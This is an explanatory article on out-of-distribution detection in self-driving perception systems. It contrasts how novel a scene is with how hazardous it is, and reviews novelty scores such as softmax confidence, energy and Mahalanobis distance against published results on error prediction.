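# Novelty versus hazard in flagged driving scenes

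## What makes a driving scene novel, and what makes it hazardous?

An automated vehicle's software turns sensor readings into steering and braking in several stages. An early stage is the perception model, a machine-learning model that lists the objects around the vehicle, with a position and usually a class (car, pedestrian, cyclist) for each. Developers train it on recorded drives in which people or other programs have marked the objects. Cameras capture colour and text, such as the state of a traffic light or the words on a sign. Lidar measures distances by bouncing lasers off nearby surfaces, while radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view. Waymo's robotaxi software matches lidar measurements to the corresponding camera pixels to locate dozens of separate objects precisely in three-dimensional space, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and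 Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. A planner then predicts how those objects will move and generates a path for the vehicle. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes a separate onboard layer that checks the planned path.

A large fleet records more driving than people can watch. Waymo's vehicles cover millions of miles a week, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), so software picks out the moments worth a closer look. Automatic labelling programs categorise these moments, and engineers retrain the models and test them in simulation.

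Developers can select driving scenes by behaviour or by unfamiliarity. Waymo's Critic program selects by behaviour, flagging poor driving in the fleet's logs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector selects by unfamiliarity. It scores how far an input lies from a model's training data and flags the scene or object when that novelty score passes a threshold. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) searched Waymo data this way in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*. They trained a detector on a small labelled pool, ran it over a large unlabelled one and scored every detected object for rareness. Human labellers annotated the rarest objects, an automatic labeller handled the rest, and the team retrained the detector on the combined data.

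The Critic flags a scene because of something the vehicle did, while an OOD detector flags it because of how the input looked. When an OOD flag reaches a reviewer, nobody yet knows whether the vehicle drove badly, or even differently.

### Novelty

A driving scene is novel only relative to a model's training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a vehicle developed for Europe; the same sign would be routine for a model with Chinese training data. Novelty can also differ between models in the same vehicle. In *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, Madala and Do point out that pedestrians are unknown to a model trained only on traffic signs, although another model in the car may detect them well. Novelty also decreases with retraining,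 so this October's Halloween costumes are less novel to a model that developers have retrained on last October's.

The Chinese sign lies outside the vehicle's operational design domain, the set of conditions for which its developers designed it. Hodge and colleagues contrast it with a European sign that belongs to the domain but appears in very few training images. Both may receive high novelty scores, but the remedy for the European sign is more data, while the remedy for the Chinese one may be to restrict the car to Europe. They also classify a sign as out-of-distribution if the model failed to learn it because of how its developers set up the training. If novelty means distance from the training data, that sign can be entirely familiar, and the failure is then a perception error.

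Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways that matter here. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(*x*) changes, but p(*y* | *x*), the relation between an input *x* and its correct label *y*, stays the same. Running a camera model at night after training it on daytime images is one example. A pedestrian in costume is another, because the image is unusual but the correct label is still "pedestrian".

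In semantic shift, the labels themselves change. Hodge and colleagues include cases where a new class appears or the definition of an existing class changes. For driving, the usual worry is a new class. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, describe a model that encounters a dog crossing the road. The model's classes come from Cityscapes, a public collection of labelled street scenes with no class for dogs, so it cannot label the dog correctly.

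Researchers use these terms differently. Ferreira and colleagues reserve "novelty" for the dog and apply "semantic shift" to known classes with new attributes or in odd positions, such as people in winter clothes or an overturned truck. Hodge and colleagues' usage is more convenient for sorting flags because it separates inputs for which the model has a correct answer available from those for which it has none.

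Jiang and colleagues also distinguish *rare* objects from *hard* ones, since models do poorly on both. A rare object is one for which the model lacks training examples, such as an oddly shaped vehicle or a pedestrian in a Halloween costume, and more data should help. A hard object is ambiguous in itself, usually because something blocks the view of it or because it is too far away to receive more than a few lidar points, and more examples help little. In one version of their method, they collected objects on which five separately trained detectors disagreed, then kept only those with more than 200 lidar points and less than 50 metres away. Disagreement alone had picked out both rare and hard objects, and this crude filter separated them well enough to be useful.

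### Hazard

Whether something is a hazard depends on what the vehicle does and the situation it is in, not on how strange the scene looks. Hard braking on an empty street at night endangers nobody outside the car, but it can cause a crash if a truck is close behind.

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) is a standard for dangers that arise without any component failing. Two of its terms recur in this field. A *functional insufficiency* is a weakness in the system, either a gap in the specification (nobody specified what to do about some uncommon road sign) or a limit on performance, such as a sensor's short range. A *triggering condition* is the specific condition in a scenario that activates the weakness and sets off a reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The weakness is inaccurate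 perception, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led the system to misidentify this particular sign. ISO calls a condition a *potential* triggering condition when nobody has yet established that it can start such a reaction. A new flag from an OOD detector identifies at most a potential triggering condition.

The standard is less tidy about "hazard" itself. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm that results from hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, and never defines hazardous behaviour. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, showed that any attempt to fill the gap from the standard's other terms goes round in a circle, and proposed to start from harm and work backwards. For the purpose of sorting flags a plain reading will do: a hazard is vehicle behaviour that could cause harm in the situation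 at hand. (ISO keeps the situation separate, and its term for the combination is "hazardous event".)

### From an odd input to harm

Several steps lie between an odd-looking scene and an injured person. The unusual input has to produce a perception error, the error has to change the driving, the changed driving has to be a hazard where it happens, and the hazard has to end in harm. Putze and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, wrote a chain of this sort as a product of probabilities. For a given harm H, they sum over every known combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E:

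P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B | T) · P(E | B, T) · P(H | E, B, T)

Each factor after the first is the probability that the chain continues, given that it has reached that point. (For an OOD flag, P(B | T) covers both the perception error and the change in driving, and T is only a candidate.) Because the factors multiply, few hazards remain at the end if the chain has a fair chance of stopping at each step. In a hypothetical case where one flagged scene in five contains a perception error, one error in ten changes the driving, and one such change in ten endangers somebody, 1,000 flagged scenes would contain 200 errors, 20 changes in driving and 2 hazards.

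The chain stops at once if the model interprets the strange input correctly, for example by reporting the person in the dinosaur costume as a pedestrian in the right place. If the model is wrong, another part of the system may compensate. ISO uses the term *multiple-point functional insufficiency* for a weakness that leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with weaknesses elsewhere. A camera model that misses a pedestrian whom the lidar detects would be an example, provided that the software gives the lidar enough weight. Madala and Do describe a vehicle that ignores the pedestrian because it ranks its cameras above its lidar. Waymo's path check can also stop a plan that risks a collision.

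A car can change how it drives without endangering anyone. If it slows for a drifting plastic bag on an empty road, it has made a mistake and lost a few seconds. Hazards also often pass without harm. Putze and colleagues describe a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The automated vehicle behind it cannot observe the load well, so it does not increase its distance. That is already a hazard, but it causes no harm unless the ice falls, and even then emergency braking may prevent a collision.

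All these probabilities depend on the vehicle as well as the road. As Putze and colleagues note, a system that mostly takes highways will spend more time behind trucks. It will therefore encounter this danger more often than one that keeps to side streets.

A hazard can also arise without any perception error. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. Driving on would be a bad plan even if the lanes were physically clear and the list of objects were correct. Waymo relies on a slower model, which uses general knowledge to interpret images, to prompt a detour.

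### What "benign" can mean

Since the chain can stop in different places, a reviewer who marks a flag "benign" may have any of three findings in mind:

- The perception model made no error. To establish this, someone has to label the scene and compare the model's output with the label.
- The model made an error that did not change the driving, for example because it took a statue on a distant lawn for a pedestrian. To establish this, someone has to rerun the planner with the error corrected.
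- The driving did change and endangered nobody, as with the plastic bag. Here the evidence is the surrounding traffic: who was near, and how fast they were moving.

A *benign flag*, in the broad sense, is one whose review finds no hazard, so the statue and the plastic bag both qualify. A count of benign flags will therefore usually come out higher than a count of flags without a perception error, and the two figures are not comparable. (The burning vehicle is the exception that runs the other way: no perception error, and a hazard all the same.)

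The broad sense can lead reviewers to discard evidence about triggering conditions. In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain that ISO 21448 requires developers to separate the occurrence of a triggering condition from exposure to a scenario in which the resulting hazard can lead to harm, and to account for any statistical dependence between them. The car that braked for a plastic bag on an empty road has the same weakness in traffic, so the flag is useful even though nobody was behind the car.

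### Four combinations

Novelty and hazard can occur together or apart. The examples in the table are illustrations, not recorded incidents.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume crosses; the model tracks the person correctly and the car yields. | An overturned truck lies across the lane; the model reports open road and the car keeps its speed. |
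| Familiar | A sedan drives ahead in daylight; the car follows at a safe distance. | A pedestrian in everyday clothes steps out from behind a parked van; the model misses the person and the car does not slow. |

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector sorts scenes by how novel they are, but a safety team needs them sorted by hazard. Ferreira and colleagues make the same criticism of research on monitors for perception models, much of which concentrates on detecting OOD data. Some OOD data is harmless and some in-distribution data is unsafe, so they would judge a monitor by how well it detects incorrect predictions.

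Jiang and colleagues would class the pedestrian by the van as hard rather than rare, because half-hidden pedestrians are common in city driving but the model lacks a clear view. Madala and Do describe a related failure in which a model detects a pedestrian in one frame and misses the same person in the next, even though the scene contains nothing new. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 78 datasets for road safety and found "anomaly" too narrow a category for what a vehicle must attend to. It added a second group, "pertinent entities", for things that are normal but critical to the current manoeuvre, such as a traffic light that turns yellow or an ordinary cut-in from the next lane.

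### Unknown to whom?

ISO 21448 has its own four-way division, which is easily confused with the table above. It sorts scenarios into known and not hazardous (area 1), known and hazardous (area 2), unknown and hazardous (area 3), and unknown and not hazardous (area 4). Safety work aims to enlarge area 1 and shrink areas 2 and 3. Reichenbächer and colleagues repeat the standard's caution that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how often they occur and how severe their consequences are. Diagrams of the areas tend to obscure this distinction.

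"Unknown" in this scheme mostly means unknown to the engineers and analysts, as Madala and Do observe. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) similarly ties the term to what one knows in advance about the scenarios that will occur in operation. A scenario can be unknown in this sense without being novel to the model, and vice versa. Engineers in a warm city know that snow exists and may have included it in their hazard analysis, even if their perception model has never trained on a snowy image. A model may also generalise correctly to things that its engineers never thought of.

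Combinations of familiar factors widen the gap between novelty and hazard. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) traces some unknown critical scenarios to an unknown factor and others to an unknown combination of known factors, such as glare, a slippery road and a sudden cut-in. If each factor is common in the training data, a detector that scores one object or image at a time could assign low novelty scores throughout, even though no engineer had foreseen the scenario.

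ISO 21448 also requires developers to set up field monitoring before release, so that they can later find scenarios they missed. Reichenbächer and colleagues take three examples from the standard: emergency reactions by the system, unexpected takeovers by the driver, and trips that end with the vehicle in a minimal-risk state such as a safe stop. A fleet can record these driving events without measuring how unusual the scene looked.

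## What do novelty scores measure?

An OOD detector reduces a scene or an object to one number, and there are several ways to compute it. Most detectors borrow a network that developers have already trained to tell known classes apart. Such a network turns an image x into a list of features z, numbers that respond to patterns the network learned in training. Its last layer multiplies the features by a set of weights for each class k and adds up the results. The total for a class is its logit, fₖ. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

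p(k | x) = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

### Four common scores

The simplest novelty score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the top class:

MSP(x) = maxₖ p(k | x)

One novelty score measures how strongly the model favors one known class over the others, and a low value counts as novel. Because the probabilities of the known classes must sum to 1, a model whose only classes are cars and pedestrians has to label a dog as one or the other, and it may do so with high confidence.

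Energy uses the logits before softmax rescales them:

E(x) = −T · log Σₖ exp(fₖ / T)

Here T is a constant, often 1, and high energy counts as novel. Energy measures how much support the image gives to all the known classes together. With T = 1, log MSP(x) = maxₖ fₖ + E(x), so MSP depends only on the differences between the logits, not on their overall size. In an example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), a familiar image and a house number from an unrelated dataset had nearly identical softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

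Mahalanobis distance works on the features instead:

M(x) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

The vector μₖ is the average of the training features for class k, and Σ is their covariance matrix, shared by all classes. Dividing by the covariance gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. The result is the squared distance to the nearest class average, so it measures how far the features lie from those of known classes.

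A density score uses a generative model to estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution. The novelty score is −log p(x), or −log p(z) if the model works on features z, which measures how uncommon such an input was in training. Jiang and colleagues used a rareness score of this type on Waymo data.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has only two features, clothing colour and body shape, which are independent and have a variance of 1. Pedestrians centre on (0, 0) and posts on (0, 2), and the two are equally common. Colour does not help to tell them apart, so the model goes by shape alone, with the boundary at 1. (All the numbers are invented.)

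A pedestrian in a costume, at (4, 0.5), lies √(4² + 0.5²) = 4.03 from the pedestrian centre and 4.27 from the post centre. About 99% of ordinary pedestrians and posts lie within 3 of their own centre. If the threshold is set at that distance, the detector flags the costumed pedestrian. The model still classifies the person correctly, because a shape of 0.5 is on the pedestrian side of the boundary. A half-hidden pedestrian at (0.3, 1.2) is only 0.85 from the post centre, so the detector does not flag this person, even though the model misclassifies them as a post.

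| Object | Distance to nearest centre | MSP | −log density | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pedestrian (0, 0) | 0 | 0.88 | 2.40 | Pedestrian (correct) |
| Costumed pedestrian (4, 0.5) | 4.03 | 0.73 | 10.34 | Pedestrian (correct) |
| Half-hidden pedestrian (0.3, 1.2) | 0.85 | 0.60 | 2.38 | Post (wrong) |

Density and distance give similar results for the costumed pedestrian. Density rates the half-hidden pedestrian as slightly more ordinary than one at the exact centre, because the two clusters overlap where the half-hidden pedestrian lies. MSP depends only on shape, so it ranks the half-hidden pedestrian as more doubtful than the costumed one. A costume that changed only colour would leave MSP at 0.88, however large the change.

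MSP does better here, but it doesn't detect errors reliably either. A fully visible pedestrian at (0, 0.8) also gets 0.60, and the model classifies that one correctly. If a pedestrian is hidden in a way that makes the shape feature reach 2, the model classifies them as a post with a confidence of 0.88.

Energy can rank either object as more novel, even when two models give the same class probabilities and therefore the same labels. If the logits are 1 − shape for pedestrians and shape − 1 for posts, the energies are −0.81 for the costume and −0.71 for the half-hidden person, who counts as slightly more novel because the energy is higher. If each logit is instead minus half the squared distance to the class centre, every probability stays the same, but the energies become 7.81 for the costume and −0.15 for the person, so the costume is far more novel. This is possible because adding the same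 amount to all of an object's logits changes its energy but not the softmax output.

### Distance and doubt

The example includes a feature that registers the costume, but real classifiers may have no feature for what is new about an object. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this makes the whole approach misconceived, whichever score a detector uses. A detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based methods such as Mahalanobis distance measure whether the input's features are far from the training features, while logit-based methods such as MSP and energy measure whether the model's choice among known labels is uncertain. Large feature distances and uncertain labels sometimes coincide with novelty, but nothing in a classifier's training ensures that they do.

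To show how distance fails, researchers trained a small image network on airplanes, cats and trucks to 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. Its training had never required features that separate cats from dogs, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats'. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen new input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the general problem the "familiarity trap": the more a new category resembles a known one, the more confidently a model confuses them.

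Li and colleagues tested whether a better distance formula could fix this, using four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on the features of both familiar and OOD images, an advantage no real detector has. On the harder OOD datasets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two. They treat its remaining error as irreducible for any feature-based method. That claim is a little strong, since a nonlinear classifier might find a separation that a linear one misses, but the error is a fair guide to how much information the features hold.

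Other errors came from features unrelated to what was new. Li and colleagues converted the features into a ranked list of directions and kept the number (32, 64, 128 or 256) that gave Mahalanobis distance its best result. This raised AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the OOD images to choose the directions, and the best 32 for one OOD dataset made detection worse on two others. The worked example has the same problem. Removing the colour feature would stop the detector from flagging costumes, but that helps only if the team already knows that costumes are harmless.

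A model's doubt is an unreliable measure of novelty because the model can be unsure about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is right and the model is unsure, even though the images come from its training distribution. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, a network trained on cars and trucks classified clear pictures of dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Li and colleagues also tested 14 networks on three OOD datasets, with the MSP threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, that threshold still accepted 66.5% of the OOD images.

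They went through the usual remedies as well:

- Larger models helped, slowly. At the same threshold, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data accepted 56% of the images in the hardest OOD dataset, against 77% for a standard ResNet-50. The oracle's error on that dataset was still over 5%.
- Outlier exposure adds unrelated images to the training set and penalises the model unless it spreads its probability evenly over the known classes for them. Detection improved on most benchmarks with new classes. However, accuracy under covariate shift fell by over 10%. For a driving model this looks like a bad trade, because covariate shift includes costumes and strange lighting.
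- A "none of these" class worked only for things that resembled its training examples. With cups and skyscrapers as the examples, a model that knew keyboards and porcupines could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Li and colleagues cite autonomous driving as a field where the next strange thing will probably not resemble the last.
- Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate how unsure the model is about its own parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulates, but the world does not contain fewer new things as a result.

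Density models describe the training distribution directly, but Li and colleagues argue that they supply only part of what is needed to identify OOD inputs. The probability of being OOD depends on a ratio, p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a density model gives only the denominator. They imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that captured the frequency of each breed would typically rate any dog as 100 times more OOD than any cat, although neither animal is new. What counts as new depends on how finely one divides the world into categories. There is no way to determine that from the data, so a fleet team has to decide whether an unusual paint colour matters.

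### The absence of the familiar

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes an explanation for why logit-based scores work as often as they do, even if they measure the wrong thing. The scores mainly detect that familiar features are missing, and hardly respond to new features. A logit is a weighted sum of features. An object from an unknown class activates fewer of the features that count in favour of any known class, so even the largest logit is low.

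In one experiment, researchers trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Images from those six classes activated about ten features above a level of 1, while images from the other four activated about six. In a separate experiment, they blurred the main object in each photograph, but not the background, to find the features that depended on the object. Across 857 photographs of unknown classes, nearly all the variation in the novelty score came from weaker responses in features that normally respond to a known object.

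The hypothesis also predicts that a familiar object will look novel when something hides it. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUROC for telling them from unknown ones fell from 0.671 to 0.540. If the visible part of the half-hidden pedestrian doesn't resemble any known object, the logits fall and the detector may well flag the pedestrian. A safety team would find that flag useful, but a researcher looking for new categories would count it as a false alarm. But if the visible part resembles a post, as in the worked example, the post logit stays high and the detector raises no alert.

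Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, accept this account of logit-based scores and add a cause, which they call the attenuation hypothesis. The logit for each class should not depend on many of the features that matter for other classes, so training gives those features weights close to zero. An unknown object may activate them strongly, but with such small weights they have little effect on the logit. For one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for real members and 8.14 for the unknown images that the network most confidently mistook for members.

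COSTARR keeps the evidence from both sides of the weights. For the top class m, it joins the raw features z to the weighted features z ⊙ wₘ (each feature times its weight) in one long vector C(x). The score is

S(x) = λₘ(x) · ½ · (1 + cos(C(x), C̄ₘ))

where λₘ is the top logit rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and C̄ₘ is the average vector for training images that the network correctly assigned to class m. A low score counts as novel. To pass as familiar, an object now has to resemble the class in the features that the class ignores as well as in those it uses. For the same ImageNet class, the average scores were 0.647 for members and 0.369 for the unknown images, a much wider gap.

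Rabinowitz and colleagues compared COSTARR with five other scores on five networks and four main sets of unknown images, after choosing the threshold on separate data. COSTARR was the most accurate every time, by varying margins. On NINCO, a dataset built to exclude ImageNet classes, its accuracy was 0.693 with a ResNet-50, against 0.675 for MSP, and 0.756 with a newer network, against 0.755 for the next-best score. On the newer networks, the raw features alone did almost as well as the full score.

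This qualifies the familiarity hypothesis more than it refutes it. The network registers some unfamiliar features that its last layer then discards. COSTARR can recover that information, but it cannot help when the network has no feature for the novelty, as with the dog images that were placed among the cats. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, had already turned back to the image for this reason. They used a type of network whose output they could trace to parts of the input, and counted whatever remained unexplained as evidence of novelty. Combining this evidence with a familiarity score reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult benchmarks.

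### A strange object beside familiar ones

Familiarity-based scores are poorly suited to street scenes because these scenes nearly always contain something familiar. Dietterich and Guyer point out that if an image contains a known object and an unknown one, the known object activates the familiar features, so the top logit is high and the unknown object goes undetected. A mattress in the road could therefore go undetected because cars are parked on either side of it.

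They suggest detecting the objects first and then scoring each one separately, as Jiang and colleagues did. The parked cars then no longer affect the mattress's score, but the detector has to find the mattress first. If the perception model treats it as part of the road, there is no object to score. Dietterich and Guyer propose research on detectors of generic "interesting image content", which would mark a region as worth attention even if it matched no class.

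Scoring by object also doesn't solve the problem that one box can contain both familiar and unfamiliar parts. Dietterich and Guyer list electric unicycles among the new vehicles that a road classifier may have to handle. A person riding one still has a head, arms and a coat, so the pedestrian logit could be high and the novelty score low. "Pedestrian" is an acceptable label for the rider, but a planner that used walking speed would wrongly predict where the rider will be in two seconds.

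### In defence of the scores

The scores can still be useful, and Li and colleagues concede that they sometimes achieve reasonable results on benchmarks. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of a ResNet-50, each trained differently on ImageNet, with eight OOD datasets. A score based on the distance to the nearest training examples had an average AUROC of 0.88, and one based on statistics from many layers of the network reached about 0.90. Dietterich and Guyer improved detection by training the network on 80 extra classes, which raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886 on one benchmark.

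Some reported failures also come from errors in the test. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than chance, to a "new" class whose examples were in the training data. The detector had correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the class and retrained the model, the AUROC was 0.911. But the same paper supports Li and colleagues on the main point. In 19 correctly built tests, a classifier with access to the OOD labels identified novel inputs from the model's responses with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched its performance.

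A better defence is that a fleet team does not need a pure measure of novelty. It can review only a small share of its scenes, so a score is worth using if the scenes it ranks highest are more useful than a random sample. An impure score may even be preferable for finding perception errors. In the tests by Krumpl and colleagues, MSP separated correctly from incorrectly classified familiar images with an AUROC of 0.85, while the score based on many layers did no better than chance, at 0.50. MSP is sensitive to uncertainty between known classes, which helps in finding these errors even though it is a defect in a novelty detector.

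The benchmark averages probably overstate how well the scores work, though, because the eight OOD datasets include handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Dietterich (2021) complained in lecture slides that such tests rarely match a real use. A system that reads postal codes, for example, is unlikely to be given a picture of a shirt. He considered new categories and changes in lighting or cameras much more relevant in practice, and a driving fleet encounters both.

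Good results may not transfer between models either. Krumpl and colleagues found that no detector was best everywhere, and that how well the detector suited the model accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC. The scores can fail altogether outside photography. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials, and each unsupervised detector's median AUROC across 264 settings was within 0.01 of chance. A team relying on a novelty score has to test it on its own perception model and driving data, and repeat the test after retraining.

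## How well does novelty predict a model's errors?

To measure how well novelty predicts errors, one needs an exact account of which inputs a model gets right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call this set the model's scope:

D_f = {x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x)}

X is the set of all inputs the task covers, f(x) is the model's output for input x, and Ω(x) is the correct answer. D_f is the set of inputs in X for which f(x) = Ω(x). A perfect error monitor would accept every input in D_f and reject all others. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would do the same with D_ID, the set of inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data. D_ID does not depend on f, so two models with the same training data share it, even if they perform differently.

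Some unusual inputs lie outside the training distribution but inside the model's scope, such as the pedestrian in a dinosaur costume whom the model tracks correctly. Flagging that scene takes up review time, and a car that acted on the flag while driving would discard a correct output. The model can also fail on ordinary inputs that lie inside the training distribution but outside its scope, such as the pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. An OOD detector working as intended will miss that error.

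A model's scope, the set of inputs it gets right, changes somewhat when its weights change, even if the architecture and training data stay the same. A retrained model may therefore make an error on a flagged scene where reviewers found no error by the previous version, and the only way to find out is to run the new model on that scene.

Scope also has a clearer edge than the training distribution. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs step by step and ran a classifier on them. At one step its accuracy had dropped by about 13%, but it still got more than 80% of the images right. Whether those images are OOD is a matter of opinion, while anyone with the labels can check whether the classifier was correct. (For a driving model somebody must still decide how far off a box may be before it counts as wrong.)

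### Perfect novelty detection on small images

Guérin and colleagues then asked how many errors an OOD detector would catch if it identified novelty perfectly. They started from three collections of small images: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which hold photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN, which holds house numbers. For each collection they assembled nine OOD datasets. Three contained new classes, three contained covariate shift (brightness, blur and pixelation), and three contained adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the network. They paired each of the 27 OOD datasets with two networks, which gave 54 tests. Since they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a detector that flagged exactly those images.

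They scored the simulated perfect detector by its recall, the share of errors that it flags, and its precision, the share of its flags that are errors. For new classes the median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of the tests the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was lower for covariate shift and adversarial images. Precision was 1 for new classes by definition, because a model without the right label cannot give the right answer. Precision was considerably lower for covariate shift, where the networks classified many of the altered images correctly.

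Even 0.93 probably overstates how well novelty predicts errors on the road, because these tests contain a far larger share of new objects than a road does. As an illustration, suppose that a network misclassifies 5% of familiar images. In a test with 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 from new classes, it makes 500 errors on the familiar images and 10,000 on the new ones, so a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of all errors. If only one image in 1,000 comes from a new class, 10,000 images contain 10 errors on new classes and about 500 on familiar ones, so the same detector catches about 2% of all errors.

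The team also compared six real detectors, and their rankings depended on whether the goal was to detect novelty or errors. Outside-the-Box, which rejects any input whose features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features, caught the most errors, but this was not apparent from tests of novelty detection. Fitting it without the training images that the network had misclassified raised its average recall slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at 0.68.

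None of this is driving data, and the networks are now history. The definition of scope has aged better than the numbers.

### Which scores find errors?

If novelty is an imperfect guide to errors, the obvious alternative is the model's own confidence. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They complained that four research communities all claimed to detect a classifier's failures but tested their methods separately. OOD researchers tested only on new classes, and scored their methods on whether an image was an outlier rather than on whether the classifier got it wrong.

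Their benchmark used six image collections, including wildlife photographs and medical images. It covered familiar test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar sub-classes of known classes (such as a breed of ape missing from the training data) and entirely new classes. The main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among images above a confidence threshold, averaged over all thresholds. Lower is better, and a method can improve its score by making fewer errors or by giving its errors lower confidence than its correct predictions.

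Maximum softmax probability (MSP), either plain or averaged over several randomised runs of the network, was best or close to best on everything except new classes. Methods from OOD research led only when the new classes were very different from the old ones. For example, when a vision transformer was tested on unfamiliar sub-classes of ImageNet objects, the average error rate among accepted images was 10.5% with MSP and 15.9% with Mahalanobis distance, an OOD method. When a vision transformer trained on house numbers was also given ordinary photographs, the rate was 5.3% with MSP and 4.9% with Mahalanobis distance.

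Jaeger and colleagues also found that, at the usual 32-bit precision, rounding turned many of the transformer's top probabilities into exactly 1, so MSP could no longer rank those images against each other. On CIFAR-10, this lowered its AUROC for errors from 0.95 to 0.86. AUROC for errors measures how well a score separates errors from correct outputs, rather than new inputs from familiar ones. A fleet that compresses its logs could lose information in the same way.

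MSP misses errors that the model makes confidently. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) looked for evidence that could reveal these errors. Their main network describes an image with 768 features, which MSP reduces to one number. A small change in the features affects that number only along a single direction, so an image could be unusual in the other 767 directions without lowering the model's confidence.

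Their detector, CANARY, uses some of what MSP discards. It removes the 512 directions in which the training features vary most, because these mostly separate the classes and MSP already reflects them. In what remains, it measures the distance from the new image to its 100th-nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the *predicted* class. It then converts this distance and MSP into percentiles among correctly classified validation images, s_r and s_m, and combines them:

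S = w · ln s_m + (1 − w) · ln s_r

A low S counts as suspicious. The weight w, chosen on familiar images, ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, so S depended mostly on confidence.

Across five networks, each tested on 77 kinds of shifted data, CANARY equalled or beat MSP in 382 of 385 cases, but the improvements were small. Its average AUROC for predicting errors was 0.8545 on the main network, against 0.8537 for MSP, and 0.841 against 0.832 on the network where MSP was weakest. Ordinary novelty scores did much worse on the main network. Distance to the nearest training examples had an AUROC of 0.494 and Mahalanobis distance 0.423, both below chance. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.807 on another network but still scored lower than MSP.

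Novelty can help predict errors beyond what confidence predicts if it measures how unusual the image is *for the class the model chose*. Shin and Kim concede that CANARY cannot catch a confident error that looks typical of the wrong class. It would miss a half-hidden pedestrian who looks just like a post.

### Results on driving data

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) tested three networks that assign a class to every pixel, all trained on the labelled street scenes of Cityscapes. They used Mahalanobis distance, computed from the networks' class probabilities, to reject doubtful pixels. This distance separated correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 on new Cityscapes images, but 0.54 to 0.73 on BDD100K, a collection from the United States and Israel.

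The networks also did much worse on BDD100K, so the score was least reliable where there were the most errors. Henriksson and colleagues had set a hypothetical requirement of at most 15% risk (measured by how poorly the predicted and labelled regions overlap) while keeping at least half the pixels. On BDD100K, meeting the risk limit meant rejecting more than 99% of the pixels. For one network, stricter rejection raised the risk on several datasets. Differences in cameras and labelling rules account for some of this, but a fleet that enters a new city with a new camera would face at least the camera difference.

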